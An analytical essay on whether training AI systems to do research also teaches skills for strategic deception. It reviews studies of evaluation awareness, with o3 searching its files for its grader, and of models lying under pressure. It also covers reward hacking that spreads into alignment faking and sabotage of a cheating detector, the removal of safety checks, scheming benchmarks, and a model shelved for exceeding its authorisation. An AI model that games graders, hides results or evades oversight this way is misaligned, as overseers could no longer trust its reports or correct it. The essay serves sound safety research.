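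Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company could no longer rule out that a model without extra safeguards would significantly undermine human control. Google had earlier treated this risk as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting it. Once a model reaches the new level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from internal use. The assessment can consider how inclined the model is to misbehave and how good Google's defences are, which are the questions a developer faces when it can no longer argue that its model is unable to scheme.

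The 2025 results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. Some of the Hugging Face agents altered records of their own actions, which is an early form of the skill that most of the 2025 models lacked.

### From 2% to 20.6%

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that one of the five skills had grown during training that wasn't meant to teach it. They studied a stretch of OpenAI's o3 training that came before any safety training and was meant only to make the model more capable. The share of alignment tests in which the model's output mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% at the start of this stretch to 20.6% by the end, although the training had included no tests of that kind.

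Remarks about being tested for alignment stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model hadn't simply started to see alignment tests everywhere. But in both capability and alignment tests, it reasoned more about grading or oversight that wasn't part of the scenario it had been shown. OpenAI calls this broader habit "metagaming". In one scenario, the model wondered whether hidden tests would run after it handed in its code. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since in at least one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

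The model also acted on these thoughts. Marius Hobbhahn says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's findings, that the model quite regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

A research model may not stay ignorant of tests. If it gets better at recognising them as it learns to do hard technical work, then it picks up some of the additional skills that deception needs without any training in deception. That would make the argument for overlap between research and deception stronger than a comparison of the two tasks suggests.

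The model may have learned to work out what a grader rewards because of how developers teach research, not because research requires it. The training graded the model's attempts, so this skill could earn reward even when the task was ordinary engineering. In the research itself, guessing how a ceramic will be measured doesn't make it conduct any better. This is only slightly reassuring for developers, because nobody has a way to train a capable research model without grading its work.

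Grading is probably not the only source of evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn believes that alignment training produced most of it in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo and OpenAI removed every example that mentioned being tested from the data for a short period of alignment training, and remarks about being tested still became more common.

The meaning of the 20.6% is open to dispute because it counts what the model wrote, and a model may recognise a test without saying so. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a model that the experimenters had not yet trained called nearly every scenario a test when asked, but it mentioned tests unprompted in only 6% to 23% of episodes on a separate benchmark. If the same is true of o3, some of the rise could be due to o3 mentioning tests more readily rather than getting better at spotting them.

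The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether OpenAI's transcripts show metagaming at all. One transcript it discusses comes from a set of questions designed to measure situational awareness. OpenAI describes one such question, which asks the model whether it is part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. The model could hardly answer that without thinking about oversight. This objection is fair for that transcript, but it doesn't explain why metagaming rose on difficult engineering tasks.

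Metagaming also seems rare outside tests. OpenAI found it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, and the model showed no awareness of being in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

### Spotting a test and making use of it

A schemer has to recognise a test and also work out what the testers hope to see, because if it guesses wrong it could misbehave in front of them and expose itself. o3 was often confused about this, and used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for nearly anything to do with safety or testing. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes misbehaved more after recognising that a setting was artificial, because it thought the test was a puzzle it was supposed to solve by unconventional means.

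Other results are less reassuring. The model behaved covertly more often when Apollo and OpenAI deleted remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. So believing it was being tested made the model behave somewhat better. A schemer would need to do this, but an honest model that dislikes being caught out could show the same pattern.

In an earlier talk, *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra explained why this would make good results hard to interpret. Suppose larger models need fewer and fewer examples before they pass a safety test. The scores would look the same whether the models were naturally safer or quicker to see what the testers want.

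### What an AI researcher has to know about itself

The strongest objection to this list is that some of these skills are not specific to deception. A good AI researcher needs to know its own limits. If the AI in the materials project knows that its software condenses old notes, it will save the furnace settings where they won't be condensed. If it knows that it often misreads graphs, it will check the figures behind them. It also needs to know how people will judge its work, or it may run five samples when its supervisor needs fifteen.

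Cotra argued that developers reward models for understanding their own situation because such models are more useful. For example, a model that knows when its training data end can say it has no information about later events instead of inventing some. She expected this understanding to grow gradually as models became larger and more general, with no clear point at which a model becomes aware.

The reply is convincing for self-knowledge, and the awareness tests support it, since reading one's own logs is part of doing a long project well. It is only partly convincing for knowledge of how work is graded. An author who knows that reviewers want error bars will include them, which harms nobody. But the ceramics research does not require the author to wonder whether the reviewers have a hidden check, or what would satisfy it.

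Two of the other skills also depend on self-knowledge. A model must know how good a chemist it is to pretend to be a slightly worse one, and it can't predict its copies unless it can predict itself. *AI Deception* cites evidence that models are often better than outside evaluators at predicting their own behaviour.

Underperforming believably and coordinating with copies both take more than self-knowledge. To underperform believably, a model has to learn which mistakes look natural to a suspicious observer. Ordinary research does not teach this, because the feedback is about whether the model made a mistake, not whether the mistake looked natural. To coordinate with copies it can't communicate with, a model has to guess which of several cover stories they will all choose. Copies that do research together can share a notebook, so they have no reason to practice this kind of guessing.

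Record-keeping is the hardest of the five to judge. An AI that has written up hundreds of batches knows what a complete record looks like, so it may be able to predict which missing entry the supervisor would notice. But it has also been rewarded for filling such gaps. Experimenters could measure whether the knowledge or the habit matters more by training one copy of a model to keep thorough laboratory records and another on equally difficult work that involves no record-keeping, then telling both to cover their tracks in the email test.

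## Sharing a skill and sharing a disposition

Telling a model to hide what it has done tests whether it can, but not whether it would unasked. The overlap argument has the same limit, since even if all of it is right, it only predicts what a model that can do research would be able to do. People trust pharmacists to fill their prescriptions even though pharmacists know which drugs could kill a customer without anyone noticing.

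Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, call the tendency to attempt something a propensity and the ability to perform it a capability. How often an AI fools its supervisor depends on both:

P(fools) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries).

Suppose one AI tries to hide a bad result in 40% of the weeks when it has one, and succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Another tries in 5% of such weeks and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Each fools its supervisor in 4% of the weeks when it has a bad result, but the supervisor catches the first AI in 36% of those weeks and the second in only 1%. The number of lies people catch is therefore a poor guide to how willing a model is to lie.

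If the overlap argument is right, practice at research makes a model more likely to succeed at strategic deception, but it doesn't follow that the model will attempt it more often. Learning to do research might make a model more honest, because scientists face consequences for getting things wrong. It might also make no difference, or it might teach the model to cheat if its graders reward work that only looks good.

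### Would research teach honesty?

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists expect one another to follow. Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who made it, share their findings, keep personal gain out of their conclusions, and examine every claim before accepting it. An AI that had absorbed these norms would report the failed batches without being asked.

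Merton saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually honest people. He thought fraud was rare because other experts check scientists' results. If he was right, an AI trained in the same way might learn to be honest only when someone is likely to check. Scientific training doesn't make everyone honest. Daniele Fanelli combined several surveys in 2009 and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. The true figure is probably higher, since some people who fake data will also lie in a survey.

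The physicist Richard Feynman gave a more practical reason for honesty in a 1974 speech at Caltech. He warned students that the first principle is not to fool yourself, and that you are the easiest person to fool. He also wanted scientists to report everything that might make their results wrong.

Research could well teach an AI not to fool itself, because if it wrongly concludes that a new ceramic recipe works, it will waste weeks on a useless material. But an AI that hides failed batches from its supervisor hasn't fooled itself. Feynman thought that honesty towards other scientists comes easily after honesty with oneself. That may be true of people who want to be honest, but careful liars also need to be honest with themselves.

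Whether training rewards honesty towards others depends on what the grader can see. If a grader gives marks for a section on limitations, the AI can earn them by describing the failed batches, or by listing five harmless limitations and leaving the batches out. The AI reviewers in *BadScientist* often recommended papers whose integrity they had questioned, so a model trained to get their recommendation would lose little reward by inventing data. Developers could reward honesty more directly by giving marks only for results that a second laboratory reproduces, but this would be slow and expensive.

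### Intelligence and the dark triad

If general ability made people more inclined to deceive, clever people should be more manipulative than others. Psychologists have looked for this link using the "dark triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism (an inflated sense of self-importance) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness).

Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples in 2013 to test two opposite ideas. One was that intelligent people exploit others because they are good at it, which some psychologists call the "evil genius" hypothesis. The other was that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for what they lack. The average correlations were close to zero, and neither idea received consistent support. A later meta-analysis by Moritz Michels also found only small correlations. A correlation of 0.1 in either direction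 would mean that intelligence accounts for 1% of the differences in a trait.

So ability and disposition seem to vary almost independently in people. But most of these studies measure the traits with questionnaires, which a clever manipulator may not answer truthfully. The evidence is also hard to apply to AI, because people at every level of intelligence grow up among others who get angry when they lie, while an AI's developers can change what it is rewarded for. The human evidence suggests that a capable AI needn't be deceitful, but we can't use it to predict what character a particular kind of training will produce.

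### Honesty in larger models

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more capable language models are more honest. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate a fact. In one, the model has to reassure customers about a product that may contain harmful substances.

The researchers also asked each model about the facts without any pressure, several times and in different ways. If its answers agreed, they treated them as its belief, and they counted a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. A model that was merely ignorant therefore didn't count as a liar. Here are five of the 30 or so models they tested:

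| Model | Accuracy without pressure (%) | Lied under pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 44.5 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.1 |

Grok 2 and the largest Llama were about equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Knowledge can't explain that difference, so it probably comes from their developers' choices in training.

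Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Part of the link between size and dishonesty comes from opportunity, since a model needs a consistent belief before it can contradict one, and the smallest Llama in the table often had none. When Ren and colleagues left out such cases, the link weakened. It disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied in any run.

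The models are old, and computing power is only a rough proxy for research ability, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the hope that models become honest simply by becoming more capable.

### When cheating spreads

Training can change a model's disposition while teaching it almost nothing new. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

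*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when users in the training data asked for the flawed code for educational purposes. Both datasets taught the model the same skill, writing insecure code, but they differed in whether writing it betrayed the user.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on bad answers in technical subjects can also make it less honest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.3 for honesty on one part of MASK after training on wrong mathematics, compared with 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. On a different benchmark, it deceived in 34.5% of cases after training on badly wrong medical advice and in 22.2% after training on good advice. However, training on badly insecure code left the deception rate at 26.8%, about the same as before any of this training.

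A research model is more likely to learn bad habits from its rewards than from wrong answers. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training programme where those tricks worked.

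As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but not in many longer tasks, the kind a research model would mostly do.

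This is the best evidence that flawed graders can make a model deceptive, but the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model how to exploit them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a milder result. A version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment. But it became more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

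### Permission to cheat

One of Anthropic's remedies, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. This seems to work because cheating with permission isn't a betrayal, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar.

At Redwood Research, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general, while models that had permission stayed close to those that never cheated. (Another group that tried to reproduce Anthropic's study found no benefit from the remedy.)

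Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to describe cheating favorably and defended that view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

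The model had apparently learned to express a belief that didn't govern its behaviour as the researchers intended. Having an AI read about scientific integrity might likewise fail to make it honest, because it could learn to explain Merton's norms well and still hide the failed batches.

Permission during training may also hide a bad disposition instead of removing it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that behaved well by default after training on insecure code, but became misaligned again when told "You are evil." Even telling them to write secure code brought back some of the misalignment.

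Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same kind of problem with other remedies. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to write them in a code-like template. Further training on 10,000 good conversations didn't fully remove this kind of effect either. Inoculation left less of the effect when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

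An AI like this might be candid whenever its supervisor chats with it, but mislead the supervisor in a furnace log that resembles its old coding tasks.

### Scheming or doing as told?

All of this assumes that researchers can tell when a model is being deceptive of its own accord. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think many studies of scheming can't establish this. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were excited by a chimpanzee called Nim until one of them reviewed the videos and saw that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs.

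If experimenters tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then show it an unethical way to do so, a model that takes that option may simply be following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues imagine telling a model to recommend one dessert and also informing it that another is better. Nobody would be frightened if the model wavered between the two. Some reports of models resisting shutdown also involve two conflicting instructions, but in a more menacing story.

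The criticism applies to part of MASK, since some of its prompts ask for disinformation, and a model that supplies it is being obedient as well as dishonest. Summerfield and colleagues want experiments with proper control conditions that could reveal a mundane explanation for a model's behaviour. They don't claim that AI cannot scheme.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) go some way towards separating skill from disposition in *SchemeArena*. They wrote 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task that it should be able to complete honestly. They could add a long-term goal, pressure such as a threat to replace the agent, hints about how to pursue the goal, or monitoring. Tests without hints were meant to measure propensity, and tests with hints capability.

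Without any of these additions, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the model. Pressure raised the rates by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised them to between 74% and 81%.

Summerfield and colleagues would expect that jump from obedient models. In one scenario, the agent's long-term goal, according to its instructions, was to "establish persistent access" and make the bank it worked for depend on it. An agent that does this is pursuing an aim its operator gave it, so it isn't scheming.

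The rates of 22% to 32% are more worrying, since nobody had given those agents a hidden goal. But Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a hint. This selected for tempting situations, so the rates don't measure how often models scheme in everyday work.

The model that judged the runs may also have labelled too many of them as scheming. In a sample that people had checked, its accuracy and its precision (the share of runs it labelled scheming that really were) were both 83.03%, and it identified every real case of scheming. These figures can all be true only if it labelled every run in the sample as scheming, and it was wrong about 17% of them. The check therefore gives no evidence that the model can recognise an honest agent, and false positives could make up a good part of a rate as low as 22%.

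The tests with hints show how hard it is to measure capability separately from willingness. Moving from light to detailed hints raised o1's scheming rate from 71% to 98%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 63% to 69%. Ruan and colleagues attribute Claude's smaller increase to its alignment, not a lack of ability. If they are right, a test meant to measure capability was still partly measuring willingness.

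Three models schemed about five points more when told that their actions were monitored. If models were honest only because someone might check, as Merton's account of scientists suggests, they should have schemed less. The instructions may have prompted the increase, since at least one version included a statement that nobody was monitoring the models' thoughts.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

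In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

A model can overstep a limit without deceiving anyone. The OpenAI model that posted its contest result on GitHub broke its instructions openly. It is unclear from the description of the tests whether GPT-6.1 Astra concealed what it did, how often it overstepped, or whether its research training contributed. The case therefore doesn't establish that the model's disposition got worse as its skills improved. It is also weak evidence of a trend, because a company shelving a model is more newsworthy than a model behaving well. It does show that a developer can have a reason to hold back a model because of what it tends to do, regardless of what it is able to do.

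### Does honesty last as skill grows?

Soares doubts that it would, since a more capable AI might get round its training as the one in *Deep Deceptiveness* did.

Research on emergent misalignment offers some reason to hope he is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice and found patterns of activity inside it associated with particular kinds of character. One, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening this pattern in ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

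So training seems to have changed something like the model's character, even on subjects the training didn't cover. Good character might spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. The AI in Soares's story had learned to avoid certain thoughts, but it could still find a way around that restriction. An AI with a general disposition to be candid would have less reason to look for one.

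The evidence for this hopeful argument is limited. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be much harder to reverse, and Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can seem fixed until a prompt resembles its old training. If 120 examples can restore a model's character, that character may also be easy to lose. None of these models was nearly as capable as the AI Soares has in mind.

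Even a steady disposition might not be enough to keep successful deception from increasing. Suppose an AI keeps trying to hide a bad result in 5% of the weeks when it has one, while its chance of success rises from 10% to 80%. The share of those weeks in which it fools its supervisor rises eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%. The share in which the supervisor catches it falls from 4.5% to 1%, so its record looks better.
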